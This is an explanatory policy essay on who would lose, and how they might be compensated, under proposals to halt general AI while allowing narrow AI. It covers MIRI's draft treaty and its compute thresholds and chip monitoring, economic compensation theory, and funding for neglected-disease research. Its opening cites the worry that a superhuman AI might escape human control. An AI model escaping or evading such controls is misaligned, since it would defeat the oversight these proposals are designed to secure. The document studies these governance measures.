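# Compensating those who lose when general AI is restricted

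## What a narrow-only rule would forbid, and who would lose by it

Since 2025 several groups have proposed that governments halt the development of more capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) but allow specialised systems to continue. They worry that a system far more capable than people might escape human control and, at worst, cause human extinction. Everyone would benefit from the lower risk, but the losses from the rule would fall unevenly. Some patients would wait longer for a cure, some countries' economies would grow more slowly than they otherwise might, and some investors would hold shares in companies that could no longer build their next product.

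Compensation is money, goods or rights that people receive because a policy leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. No government has adopted a narrow-only rule, so none has had to decide whom to compensate or how. But the published proposals are specific enough to show what such a rule would forbid and who would be affected.

### Narrow and general AI

Narrow AI is AI built for one kind of task. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, a standard example, uses the sequence of a protein's building blocks to predict the shape the protein folds into, and does nothing else. General AI can do most kinds of cognitive work at or above human level. ChatGPT is the familiar example of a system heading that way, since it drafts letters, writes software and answers medical questions with the same underlying model. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) put the chatbots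 of early 2025 at about the level of an average person. He reserved the term "full" artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a system that does roughly all human intellectual work, unsupervised, at expert level or better.

The distinction between narrow and general AI is useful to a regulator because the range of things a narrow system can do is predictable. A chess program may play a move that nobody foresaw, but it will only play chess. Aguirre points out that the range of things a general system can do may surprise the people who trained it.

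The line between narrow and general AI is not always clear. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (*Nature*, 2026) describes a model that learned from 9 trillion "letters" of DNA from organisms of every kind. Evo 2 handles many different problems in biology and none outside it, so it counts as narrow here. But according to Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes*, its developers used about 150 times as much computing power as AlphaFold required. This matters because the leading proposals measure danger by computing power.

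### The MIRI draft agreement

A narrow-only regime stops the development of more capable general AI while allowing narrow AI. The most detailed text that comes near this is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out fifteen articles for a coalition that the United States and China would lead and other states would join. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They expect the halt to last until researchers know how to build such a system safely, which could take decades.

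The draft works mainly by counting arithmetic. Training an AI model consists of a huge number of additions and multiplications, and the total (in "floating-point operations", or FLOP) gives a rough guide to how capable the model will be. Regulators can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists. The draft sorts training runs by this total:

| Size of training run | Rule under the draft |
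|---|---|
| Below 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Developers submit code and data in advance; American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing |
| Above 10^24 | Banned, unless the coalition grants an exemption |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Banned above 10^23 |

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a training run at the ban line would cost around a million dollars. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as many operations. The line is low on purpose, because nobody knows how much training would produce a superintelligence. The paper compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff, where the sensible thing is to brake early. It also concedes that a limit set too low would leave "a huge amount of value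 on the table".

Two further controls support the thresholds. The first would require owners of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, to house them in facilities open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about two years to reach the banned level of computation, so a small hidden cluster could not reach it quickly. The second control covers research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take about 4 × 10^22 three years later, well within the permitted range. The draft therefore restricts research that would make general systems much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on faster and more efficient AI chips.

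Narrow AI research on medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials and climate modelling is "permitted and encouraged". MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* confirms that the coalition's technical body could authorise specialised training runs, such as medical ones, and the full draft allows these runs to exceed the ban line.

Even so, the rule would restrict some narrow AI. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations needed to train a model by multiplying the number of its adjustable values by the amount of data and then by six. For the larger version of Evo 2, which has 40 billion such values, this gives about 2 × 10^24 operations, twice the ban line. A successor would need an exemption before training could begin. Specialist developers would also have to use chips that had stopped improving, and for any training run above 10^22 operations they could use only techniques on an approved list. Patients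 would therefore also lose some of the narrow AI they would otherwise have had.

The draft is not quite a narrow-only rule, because it halts further progress but leaves existing general models in use. MIRI explicitly says people could keep running models from before the agreement, including those above the ban line. By Scher and colleagues' count, 50 to 100 models above that line already existed in mid-2025. Developers could also train new general models that stayed under the limit. The world would give up the next generation of general models and all later ones.

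The size of the loss depends on when the freeze comes, because a later freeze leaves people with better general systems. But people might not be able to keep using those systems freely. The drafters left the use of existing models alone because, as of August 2025, it was not obvious that running them could speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. They accept that once models can do a large part of AI research, governments would have to control what people run as well as what they train. Under that stricter kind of agreement, users would lose services they already rely on, a more visible loss than a product that never appeared. When Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) republished the proposal in July 2026 under the same title, they repeated their warning that advances in AI could make it less effective.

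### Two looser proposals

Aguirre would draw the line at systems that combine three properties he considers dangerous together: autonomy, generality and high intelligence. Humans have all three, and he wants to keep machines from having them all at once. He proposes hard caps on the computation used to train and run AI, plus strict legal liability for developers of systems that combine the three properties and lighter liability for systems that lack one of them. He calls the systems that would still be allowed "Tool AI". In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, these include narrow systems, general systems that only answer questions, and general systems at human but not superhuman level. His proposal would allow much more than a narrow-only rule, so fewer people would lose by it.

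He also thinks they would lose less than they fear, and perhaps "surprisingly little". People have barely begun to use existing systems, he argues, and some of the best scientific tools are already narrow. There are plenty of human physicists who would make good use of better tools, so physics does not need an artificial one. If superintelligence turns out to offer something that tools cannot, humanity can build it later, once it is safe, and "almost everyone" will still benefit.

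This is a strong argument for caution, since extinction, unlike a delay, is permanent. But it is a weak estimate of what would be lost. Aguirre shows that tools would help researchers, which few people doubt, but does not compare how fast they would work with how fast general AI would. The point about physicists is also weaker in countries with few experts, where a system that stands in for a missing doctor or engineer is worth more than one that assists a doctor or engineer who is already there. The losses behind the word "almost" include everyone who would die during the wait.

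Of the three texts, the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has the broadest support and is the least specific. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. The Declaration originated in New Orleans in January 2026, and its website now lists more than 900 people and 313 organisations as signatories. Among them are the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and the former Obama adviser Susan Rice. They want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The Declaration contains no thresholds and no list of permitted systems, so a government could satisfy it with something like Aguirre's scheme or with something as strict as MIRI's.

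### Who loses, and what

Patients have the most at stake. Aguirre concedes that cures will take longer and calls this "a real cost". The loss is a forgone benefit, meaning a gain that general AI would have brought and that narrow AI brings later or not at all. Someone with a mild chronic condition may be able to tolerate the delay, but someone with a fatal disease may die before a treatment arrives.

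Poorer countries stand to lose a chance at faster growth. Cheap general AI might supply skills that these countries lack and would otherwise take generations to train. Nobody knows how much it would have helped, so the loss is hard to price. Scher and colleagues do not mention poorer countries when they list the costs of their plan. These countries would also have little say under the draft agreement. Its governing council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and could amend the agreement without the consent of the other countries. A country that wanted to start making its own AI chips would need the council's unanimous approval to import the machinery.

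Companies and investors would lose money, and their losses are comparatively easy to see. AI developers could still sell access to their existing models, so they would keep some revenue. But investors have paid for growth that depended on models the rule would forbid. Chip designers would lose their next designs and might face a limit on production. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier research, and many of them would have to find other work.

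States would give up a lead in AI, or the chance of one. The MIRI drafters admit that their plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". The value of that lead depends on how long it would have lasted. In 2025 the drafters guessed that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. China, for its part, would give up the chance to overtake the United States.

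Most of these losers would also gain. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10 per cent, and extinction would kill shareholders and finance ministers too. They add that a halt would reduce the danger of mass unemployment and of misuse. Many people seem to think they would gain. In a March 2026 poll on the website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 69 per cent of 1,004 likely American voters wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. But the gain varies from person to person as much as the loss does. A healthy twenty-year-old has decades of life to protect, while a patient with a year to live gets very little from a lower risk of catastrophe in the 2030s and may be someone a faster cure would have saved.

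### What the proposals offer in return

None of the three texts contains a plan for compensating these groups. The nearest thing in the MIRI draft is aimed at governments. Scher and colleagues suggest that states that join could receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while those that refuse could face sanctions. They count the right to own and run AI chips under supervision as an incentive to join, but this is less generous than it sounds, because many countries can already buy such chips without supervision.

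The draft does include some money for hardware owners. Governments might buy chips outright or subsidise electricity for owners who move them into monitored buildings, and the draft notes that the American constitution requires payment when the state seizes private property. For displaced researchers, it cites a centre set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. These payments are mainly meant to secure compliance, by bringing chips into the open and keeping experts away from forbidden projects. The draft offers no payment to patients, who have nothing to hand over or withhold.

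Aguirre discusses a universal basic income, royalties for people whose data trains AI, and a public fund that would own shares in AI companies and pay dividends. He means these as remedies for job losses and the concentration of wealth, both of which he expects even under the rule. They could also compensate people for slower growth, though he does not propose them for that.

The Declaration addresses the matter in only one sentence, which says that the benefits and prosperity AI creates "should be shared broadly". Its signatories also oppose government bailouts for AI companies. Paying a company for assets that a new law has made worthless is not quite a bailout, since the state caused the loss, but a government that tried it could expect people to call it one.

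More developed ideas come from other writers and from other fields, such as health and climate policy. The table lists the main ones and who each is meant for.

| Form of compensation | Meant for | What it would make up for |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist AI for diseases of the poor | Patients in poorer countries | Cures that general AI might have found |
| Faster approval of narrow medical systems | Patients everywhere | Time lost in waiting for treatments |
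| Windfall and wealth funds, which pay out a share of very large AI profits | The general public, and poorer countries if the fund pays abroad | Income from faster growth |
| Benefit sharing: giving other countries access to AI systems, resources or proceeds | Poorer countries | Skills and growth that general AI might have brought |
| Side payments: something of value given to a state for joining and staying in | States that give up a lead or hesitate to join | Strategic and economic advantage |
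| Buyouts | Companies and investors | Assets that the rule makes worthless |

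## Who has a claim to compensation, and measured against what

Before choosing among these forms of compensation, a government would have to decide who lost because of the rule, and how much. Economists have two standard tests for a policy that helps some people and hurts others. The tests show what difference a payment makes, but they do not settle whom to pay.

### The Pareto and Kaldor-Hicks tests

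A policy passes the Pareto test if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Hardly any real policy passes. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a looser standard. A policy passes the Kaldor-Hicks test if the winners gain enough to repay the losers in full and still be better off, even if they never repay them.

Kaldor had in mind the repeal of the English Corn Laws in 1846, which helped people who bought bread and hurt landowners. According to *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, he thought an economist could recommend such a reform if the gains were large enough to cover the landowners' losses. He considered whether to actually pay the landowners "a political question".

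Suppose a rule that allows only narrow AI affects three people. Ana is young and healthy, and the lower risk of catastrophe is worth $100,000 to her. Ben has a disease that general AI might have cured sooner, and he would need $30,000 to make up for the delay. Carl owns shares in an AI company and loses $40,000.

| | Rule without payment | Rule if Ana pays Ben and Carl |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | +$100,000 | +$30,000 |
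| Ben | −$30,000 | 0 |
| Carl | −$40,000 | 0 |
| Total | +$30,000 | +$30,000 |

Without payment, the rule passes the Kaldor-Hicks test, because Ana gains more than Ben and Carl lose between them. It fails the Pareto test, because Ben and Carl are worse off. If Ana pays them $70,000, it passes both. The payment doesn't change the total gain, so it has to be justified on other grounds.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* sets out the main objections to the Kaldor-Hicks test. The Pareto test is enough by itself if the winners compensate the losers, and if they don't, the fact that they could have is "a meager consolation". The Kaldor-Hicks test also favours the rich, since it measures a gain by what someone would pay for it. It can give contradictory results too. In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky showed that a policy may pass the test and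 its repeal may then pass as well. This can happen when a policy leaves society with more of one good and less of another, which is roughly what a narrow-only rule does by increasing safety and slowing medical progress.

Putting a price on Ben's loss is harder than the table suggests, because we must first decide whether he is entitled to the cure. The most he would pay for a cure may be far less than the least he would accept to give one up. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law shows that these two figures can differ even for a simple fall in the price of a good. For a fatal disease the gap could be enormous, because Ben can't pay more than he has, while perhaps no sum would persuade him to give up his life. If he has a right to the cure, the rule passes the test only if it is worth more to Ana than whatever he would accept, and it may well fail. If he has no such right,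 it only has to be worth more to her than what he could pay, and it probably passes.

### Three baselines

A baseline is the position against which someone measures a loss. Carl seems to have a better claim than Ben, since Carl owned his shares and Ben never had the cure. *Should Trade's 'Losers' be Compensated?* similarly argues that people hurt by international trade bear one of the burdens of a competitive economy, but have not lost property or anything else they were entitled to. On this view, free trade can be fair without compensation.

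Ben and Carl differ less than they seem to, though. When Carl bought his shares, part of the price was for profits from models that did not exist yet. If a share cost $100 and $60 of that reflected models that the rule forbids, then Carl's $60 loss is also the loss of a benefit he never had. He could buy that benefit in advance on the stock market, but no market sells future access to an undiscovered drug.

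A government could measure losses against at least three baselines: people's position today, the future they could have expected with general AI, and a fair share of AI's gains. Whether someone counts as a winner or a loser can depend on which baseline it chooses. The example below compares Grace, a farm worker in a poorer country, with Victor, an investor, using invented figures for lifetime income in thousands of dollars.

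If today's conditions continued, Grace would earn 100 and Victor 1,000. General AI would raise this to 130 for Grace and 1,500 for Victor if all went well, but it carries the 10 per cent risk of extinction that Scher and colleagues cite, in which case both would earn nothing. Grace's expected income with general AI is therefore 0.9 × 130 = 117, and Victor's is 1,350. Counting death only as lost income badly understates the harm, but it keeps the sums simple. Under the rule, narrow AI would raise Grace's income to 110 and Victor's to 1,040. Together they would gain 50 compared with today's conditions, so an equal share would be 25 each.

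| Baseline | Grace, who gets 110 under the rule | Victor, who gets 1,040 under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Today's position | 100, so she gains 10 | 1,000, so he gains 40 |
| Expected future with general AI | 117, so she loses 7 | 1,350, so he loses 310 |
| Equal share of the gains from narrow AI | 125, so she is 15 short | 1,025, so he is 15 over |

The easiest baseline to measure is what people have now. Under this baseline, a worker who loses a job or an owner whose equipment becomes useless has a claim, but a patient waiting for a cure does not, because the disease would have made the patient worse off anyway.

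Measuring losses against the expected future with general AI comes closest to the ordinary meaning of compensation, since it compares people's lives under the rule with what they would otherwise have been. But the result depends on the chance of catastrophe, which nobody knows. If it is 20 per cent, Grace's expected income with general AI falls to 104 and the rule leaves her better off. She breaks even at about 15 per cent. Someone who thinks there is no danger would say she has lost 20. People who disagree about the risk will therefore disagree about whether Grace has lost anything, and a claims office could hardly settle that disagreement. This baseline also favours people who would have done well out of AI. A fund that paid in proportion to these losses would give Victor about $44 for every dollar it gave Grace.

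A fair-share baseline would move money from Victor to Grace, even though both are better off than today. It avoids having to estimate the odds of extinction, at least if the gains to be shared are those that narrow AI actually brings. But people would have to agree on what is fair, and an equal split is only one option. Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, objects that claims about an "unfair" burden often assume the baseline they need to defend. The objection is reasonable, and a payment on this baseline is closer to redistribution than to compensation. A fair-share baseline may still be the most workable basis for helping patients and poorer countries, who would get little or nothing if the baseline were today's position.

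### The case for paying

The simplest argument for compensation is that it is unfair for a few people to bear much of the cost of everyone's safety. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, complained that past reforms had gone through without compensation and left "a roll of victims, sufficient to give all sound policy a bad name". He wrote that whether to pay is a question of distribution, and that people's interests differ too much for any general principle, so he did not think reformers should always pay. But he wanted economists to plan each reform with a way to compensate the losers, and to count any harm done by raising the money.

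Another argument starts from consent. The philosopher Robert Nozick held that people have strong rights, and that others normally need their consent to cross them. No government could get the consent of everyone affected by an AI rule. According to *Reason*'s review of *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, Nozick held that society may forbid risky activities if it compensates the people it stops for the disadvantages this causes. The review's example is a machine on someone's own land that will probably never explode, but might destroy the neighbourhood if it did.

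In *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) also considered allowing risky activities if the person responsible pays either those actually harmed or everyone exposed to the risk. Paying only those harmed would not work for extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or to collect. Paying everyone exposed would mean that an AI company owed money to the whole world for each dangerous project, and Nozick expected such schemes to be enormously expensive to run. A ban with compensation looks more practical than either.

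His principle also allows for compensation in kind. In his theory, a protection agency that stops outsiders from enforcing justice themselves may have to offer them its own services free or at a discount. A state that stopped people from using general AI might similarly owe them narrow tools that do some of the same work. Read strictly, however, the principle covers only people who are themselves forbidden to do something, such as developers and perhaps users. It does not cover a patient who hoped to benefit from a developer's research.

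Another argument for compensation rests on legitimate expectations. Investors and workers made plans under the old law, and some governments may have encouraged them to. Michael Trebilcock, a law professor at the University of Toronto, makes this point about reforms in general in *Dealing with Losers* (2014), excerpted in *Policy Options*. Kaplow replies that the argument is circular. Investors will expect compensation for changes in the law only if governments usually provide it, so their expectations can't show whether compensating them is the better practice.

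*On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* gives a stronger reason for protecting people who followed the old rules. Adjusting to a new rule is costly, and the benefit is only the improvement over the old one. If a factory has already installed a decent filter, replacing it with a slightly better one may cost more than the cleaner air is worth. It can then make sense to exempt the factory from the new rule, which is called grandfathering. MIRI's draft grandfathers existing AI models. The same reasoning would not protect a plan to train a much more dangerous model, because preventing that danger is the purpose of the rule.

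### The case against paying

Until the 1980s, legal scholars generally thought people deserved some relief when a change in the law hurt them. Adler, in *Legal Transitions*, credits a single article with overturning this view, Kaplow's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986). Kaplow argued that the risk of a new law is much like any other business risk. Governments don't usually compensate a company when its customers lose interest, and he thought they generally shouldn't when the law changes either.

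The prospect of compensation affects decisions made before a restriction. Kaplow compares it to building on a flood plain. If owners know that the government will pay for flood damage, they build too much, because they keep the profits in dry years and pass the losses to taxpayers in wet ones. The same would apply to AI. Suppose a project costs $100 million and will earn $150 million if general AI stays legal, but nothing if a ban arrives first. If investors put the chance of a ban at 40 per cent, they expect earnings of 0.6 × $150 million = $90 million, which is less than the cost, so they don't invest. If the government promises to refund the cost after a ban, they expect $90 million + 0.4 × $100 million = $130 million, so they do. Taxpayers are then backing a project that loses money on average and that the government may soon want to stop.

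Kaplow thinks markets can deal with much of the remaining risk. A large company's shareholders can spread their money across many firms. A smaller investor can sometimes buy insurance, and still has a reason to be careful if the insurer charges more for larger or riskier projects. Using a formal model in *Government Relief for Risk Associated with Government Action*, he found government relief inefficient even when private insurance also makes people somewhat careless.

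Kaplow acknowledges that his argument depends on the reform being a good one, because softening the effects of a mistaken law does some good. People who doubt that general AI is dangerous therefore have no reason to accept his conclusion. He also points out that governments should treat gains and losses similarly. A government that paid AI companies for their losses would need to explain why it did not tax the makers of narrow systems, who would gain when their competitors disappeared.

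Even for someone who accepts the danger, the argument applies much better to Carl, who could have foreseen a ban and bought different shares, than to Ben. Ben did not choose his illness in the hope of a cure, and no ordinary insurance policy covers the late arrival of a medical discovery. Paying him would hardly distort anyone's choices. Hicks saw some merit in what he called the "hard-boiled" view that losers should have allowed for the risk, especially when new inventions cause the loss. But he warned that reformers who always took this view would weaken the case for reform.

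A separate objection is that nobody has a right to a benefit that endangers others. If a company has no right to expose billions of people to a serious risk of death, then a government that stops it takes away nothing the company was entitled to. But many ordinary activities also put others at risk. Nozick notes that society allows mines and railways, even though they endanger passers-by as much as a forced game of Russian roulette would if the gun had enough chambers. He could find no principled way to set a limit on acceptable risk within a theory of natural rights. A 10 per cent chance of human extinction would surely exceed any sensible limit, but a one-in-a-billion chance might not. The strength of this objection therefore depends on how strong the evidence is that general AI is dangerous.

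The argument also has less force against patients like Ben, who endangers nobody. He can't demand that others run a grave risk for his sake, but he can still ask for help because he is ill and the rule has made his wait longer. That claim doesn't depend on any right to general AI.

### Paying to get a reform passed

A government that rejected every moral argument for compensation might still have to pay it to get a restriction passed. Trebilcock, in *The political economy of policy transitions*, criticises economists who expose a bad policy and expect politicians to abandon it, as well as those who think that interest groups make reform almost impossible. He thinks political leaders can usually get a good reform through if they reduce the losses and appeal to people's values as well as their interests.

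His most striking example is the abolition of slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833. Parliament agreed to pay slave-owners £20 million, almost 40 per cent of the national budget. Only children under six went free at once, while the others became "apprentices" due for release in 1838 and 1840. William Wilberforce and many other abolitionists accepted these terms because plantation owners were powerful in the House of Lords. Compensation followed political power instead of moral claim, since the owners received all the money and the people they had enslaved received none.

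Climate policy raises the same problem. *Transition Policy for Climate Change Mitigation* (2018) predicts that owners of polluting businesses, their workers and the towns that depend on them will press for help as countries cut emissions, and may stall or reverse the laws if they don't get it. AI companies could do the same, but patients have no such leverage, so a government that paid only to overcome opposition would probably leave them out.

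Trebilcock's other methods are grandfathering and gradual introduction. Gradual introduction suits car-efficiency standards, where a few more years of the old cars do limited harm. But it is a poor fit for a narrow-only rule, because a single training run during the delay might produce the system the rule was meant to prevent. That leaves money and substitute services as the main ways to win people over.

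Some opposition would come from people who do not know whether they will lose. In *Resistance to Reform*, Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) showed that a majority may reject a reform that would benefit a majority. In their example, scaled up here to 100 workers and sums of $200, each of the 40 workers in one industry is certain to gain $200 from a cut in import tariffs. Of the 60 workers in the other industry, 20 will switch jobs successfully and also gain $200 each, while 40 will lose $200 each. Everyone knows these totals, but none of the 60 knows who will be among the 20 who gain.

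For each of the 60, the expected result is (20 × $200 − 40 × $200) ÷ 60, a loss of about $67. They all vote no, and the reform fails by 60 to 40, although 60 workers would have gained from it. Fernandez and Rodrik assume that the voters are rational and not especially afraid of risk, so uncertainty about who will gain is enough to defeat the reform.

Voters may also make the opposite mistake and approve a reform that turns out to hurt most of them, but then they find out and can repeal it. When they reject a good reform, they learn nothing new and keep rejecting it, which gives existing policy an advantage. Fernandez and Rodrik point to South Korea, Chile and Turkey, where authoritarian governments opened up trade against the wishes of businesses, which later became the reform's strongest defenders.

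A narrow-only rule might not win people over in this way. A Korean exporter could see new orders coming in, but nobody would find out that the rule had saved their life, while investors would see their losses at once. However, *Resistance to Reform* (2004), a later comment on the paper, argues that a reform draws people into the activities it favours, and that they then vote to keep it. Engineers and investors who moved into narrow AI could come to support the rule for that reason.

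Compensation can also change the vote. In the tariff example, the 40 losers need $8,000 in all. If the 60 winners share the bill, each pays about $133 and keeps $67. A worker in the uncertain industry now has a one-in-three chance of gaining $67 and otherwise loses nothing, so voting yes makes sense. But Fernandez and Rodrik note that the winners are a majority after the reform and could vote not to pay.

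## Directing specialist AI at the diseases of the poor

Patients who lose the chance of an earlier cure could receive other medical progress as compensation. A government that restricted general AI could pay for narrow AI aimed at tuberculosis, malaria and other diseases that mostly affect poor people. These tools would still be legal, and people with these diseases badly need them. Governments and charities have decades of experience funding medicines that companies won't develop on their own.

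### Why companies neglect these diseases

A drug company spends most of its money before it sells any drugs, and must earn it back from patients, insurers or governments that can pay well above the manufacturing cost. Few such customers need drugs for sleeping sickness, an infection spread by tsetse flies and usually fatal without treatment. According to the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi), a nonprofit that develops medicines, private companies very rarely invest in diseases like this one unless a nonprofit brings them in with public or charitable money.

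Dengue, a mosquito-borne virus, attracted more industry research once it had paying customers. The disease spread into several rich countries as the climate warmed. Impact Global Health's *G-FINDER 2024* (2025), an annual survey of research funders, found that industry spent $152 million on dengue research in three years, more than in the survey's first twelve years. The survey no longer counts dengue vaccines as a neglected area of research.

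| Disease | Recent toll | Research spending in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | 1.13 million deaths in 2025 | $806 million |
| Malaria | 610,000 deaths in 2024 | $690 million |
| Sleeping sickness | Under 600 cases in 2024 | $25 million |

The TB death toll is from the World Health Organization (WHO), as reported by Shetty (2026) in *Global Tuberculosis Burden Declining, But Five Years Behind Schedule*. The malaria figure is from WHO's *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025), which adds that 95 per cent of the deaths were in its African region, most of them among children under five. Research spending is about $700 for each TB death and $1,100 for each malaria death. For sleeping sickness it is more than $40,000 a case, but only because earlier treatments worked and few cases remain. There were an estimated 300,000 cases in 1998, according to Pharmacally's *CHMP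 Backs Single-Dose Acoziborole to End Gambiense Sleeping Sickness Era*.

Estimates of spending vary with what they include. The $806 million for TB comes from TB Alliance's *Funding for TB and Neglected Disease Research Must Increase* (2025), while the Treatment Action Group, a campaigning organisation, counted $1.2 billion for the same year. Both are far below the $5 billion a year that countries agreed to at the United Nations in 2023. Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025) puts spending on research into all neglected diseases at $4.17 billion in 2023, 63 per cent of it from governments. None of it went to trachoma, an eye infection that can cause blindness. Several of the largest drug companies each spend more than twice that total on their own research.

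The research may be worth far more than the low spending on it suggests. TB Alliance, which develops TB drugs and so stands to gain from a high estimate, cites one that neglected-disease research returns more than $400 for every dollar spent. That return consists mainly of longer and healthier lives, which a company can't turn into revenue when its customers are poor. Even if the estimate were ten times too high, research would return more than $40 per dollar and would still be a cheap way to help people.

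AI does not change these incentives by itself. In *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives*, Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues (2024) observe that commercial interest tends to guide widely used technologies, and they propose 18 milestones to steer AI research towards the public good. If a narrow-only rule pushed thousands of engineers out of general AI, most would presumably work on profitable diseases unless somebody paid them to do otherwise.

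### Five ways to pay for research

| Method | Who pays | What triggers payment | Who gets the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant to a product partnership | Governments and charities | A funder accepts a research plan | Patients, on terms set in the contract |
| Prize | Governments and charities | Someone meets a published target | Depends on the rules; often the winner's customers |
| Advance market commitment | Donors, with a contribution from the countries that use the product | A company delivers an approved product | Countries that order it, at a capped price |
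| Priority review voucher | Usually another drug company, which buys the voucher | The United States approves a drug for a listed disease | Whoever the developer chooses to supply |
| Health Impact Fund (proposed) | Governments | Patients' health measurably improves | Everyone, at roughly the cost of production |

**Grants and product partnerships.** A product partnership is a nonprofit that raises money, hires laboratories and companies to do the work, and negotiates in advance who will get the result. DNDi is one. In the 2000s it wanted a single pill that combined two malaria drugs, and it offered to pay for the trials if the French company Sanofi took out no patent and sold an adult course for at most $1. Scientific American's *Busting the Billion-Dollar Myth* reports that the two drugs then cost two to three times as much when bought separately. Regulators approved the pill in 2007, Sanofi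 met the target price from the start, and patients in Africa have since received hundreds of millions of pills. The project cost DNDi about $14 million.

A new molecule costs more. DNDi estimates it can develop one for €60 million to €190 million, including the cost of failures. The drug industry's usual figure is $2.6 billion, but Health Policy Watch warns that the two are not directly comparable. The industry figure includes the return investors could have earned elsewhere, and DNDi works only on a few infectious diseases.

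DNDi's newest medicine, acoziborole, treats the most common form of sleeping sickness with a single dose of three tablets. In a trial of about 200 patients, with no comparison group, treatment succeeded in up to 96 per cent of cases after 18 months, according to MSF South Asia. Global Health EDCTP3's *EMA issues positive opinion for new treatment against sleeping sickness* (2026) reports that the European Medicines Agency gave the drug a favourable opinion in February 2026. The opinion covers only patients aged 12 or over. Sanofi will donate the drug to WHO.

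A funder that gives grants pays for failures too, and has to guess which scientists will succeed. But grants let a government that wants to compensate patients settle price and supply before it pays. It could do the same with an AI laboratory, for instance by requiring that any drug discovered with the laboratory's model be free of patents in poorer countries.

A prize shifts the risk of failure from the funder to the researchers, and the funder doesn't have to choose a team in advance. Britain's Longitude Prize, launched in 2014, paid £8 million in 2024 to Sysmex Astrego for a test that shows within about 45 minutes which antibiotics will work on a urinary infection. But a prize must be large enough to make up for the chance of failure. If an attempt costs $50 million and one in ten succeeds, a sensible investor wouldn't try for less than $500 million. Small laboratories may also be unable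 to borrow enough to fund their work until the prize is awarded.

In an **advance market commitment**, donors promise to top up the price of a product that does not exist yet, or that companies do not yet make in large enough quantities. The best-known case is the vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2009 Italy, Britain, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion, with the aim of supplying 200 million doses a year to poorer countries through Gavi, an international vaccine fund. A company that promised to supply a share of those doses for ten years would receive the same share of the money.

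Pfizer and GSK each signed up in 2010 to supply 30 million doses a year. For each company, the sums worked like this:

- Its share of the target was 30 million ÷ 200 million = 15 per cent, so it could earn 0.15 × $1.5 billion = $225 million from the donors' fund.
- Over ten years it would deliver 300 million doses at no more than $3.50 each, which Gavi and the countries themselves would pay. That comes to as much as $1.05 billion.
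- The donors' fund added $3.50 to the price of the earliest doses, so the company received $7 for each. At that rate the $225 million ran out after about 64 million doses.
- Total revenue was therefore up to $1.275 billion, or $4.25 a dose on average. The same kind of vaccine cost around $100 a dose in the United States.

Companies received the extra money early, when they had factories to pay for, and the price cap protected countries afterwards. If no company had produced a suitable vaccine, the donors would have kept their $1.5 billion.

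The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported in a 2020 review that the scheme had helped to immunise more than 150 million children and save an estimated 700,000 lives. In Gavi's countries, pneumococcal vaccine also reached the level of coverage seen in the rest of the world about five years sooner than rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. This suggests that the commitment helped, though the two vaccines differ in other ways. Critics such as Médecins Sans Frontières objected that much of the money went to two rich companies for vaccines they had already developed. The scheme seems to have worked mainly by getting factories built, so it is weaker evidence that a commitment could lead to a discovery. A commitment for a TB drug that nobody has designed would have to be much larger, for the same reason that a prize would.

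In 2007 the US Congress created priority review vouchers, which reward drug development for neglected diseases without needing a large budget. A company that wins American approval for a drug against a listed tropical disease receives a voucher for a faster review of another drug, with a target of about six months instead of ten. It can use the voucher on a profitable drug of its own or sell it. Buyers have paid from under $100 million to $350 million for vouchers from this scheme and a similar one for rare childhood diseases. A voucher is valuable because it lets a company start selling a profitable drug a few months earlier, so the larger the market for the buyer's drug, the larger the reward for developing the tropical disease drug. Issuing many more vouchers would lower their price.

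The philosopher Thomas Pogge and the economist Aidan Hollis proposed the **Health Impact Fund** in 2008. A company that registered a medicine with the fund would sell it everywhere at about the cost of making and distributing it. In return, the company would receive a share of a fixed annual pool for ten years, in proportion to the health gains from its medicine. Pogge and Hollis suggested a pool of at least $6 billion a year. From a pool of $6 billion, the maker of a medicine that accounted for 5 per cent of the measured improvement would receive $300 million that year.

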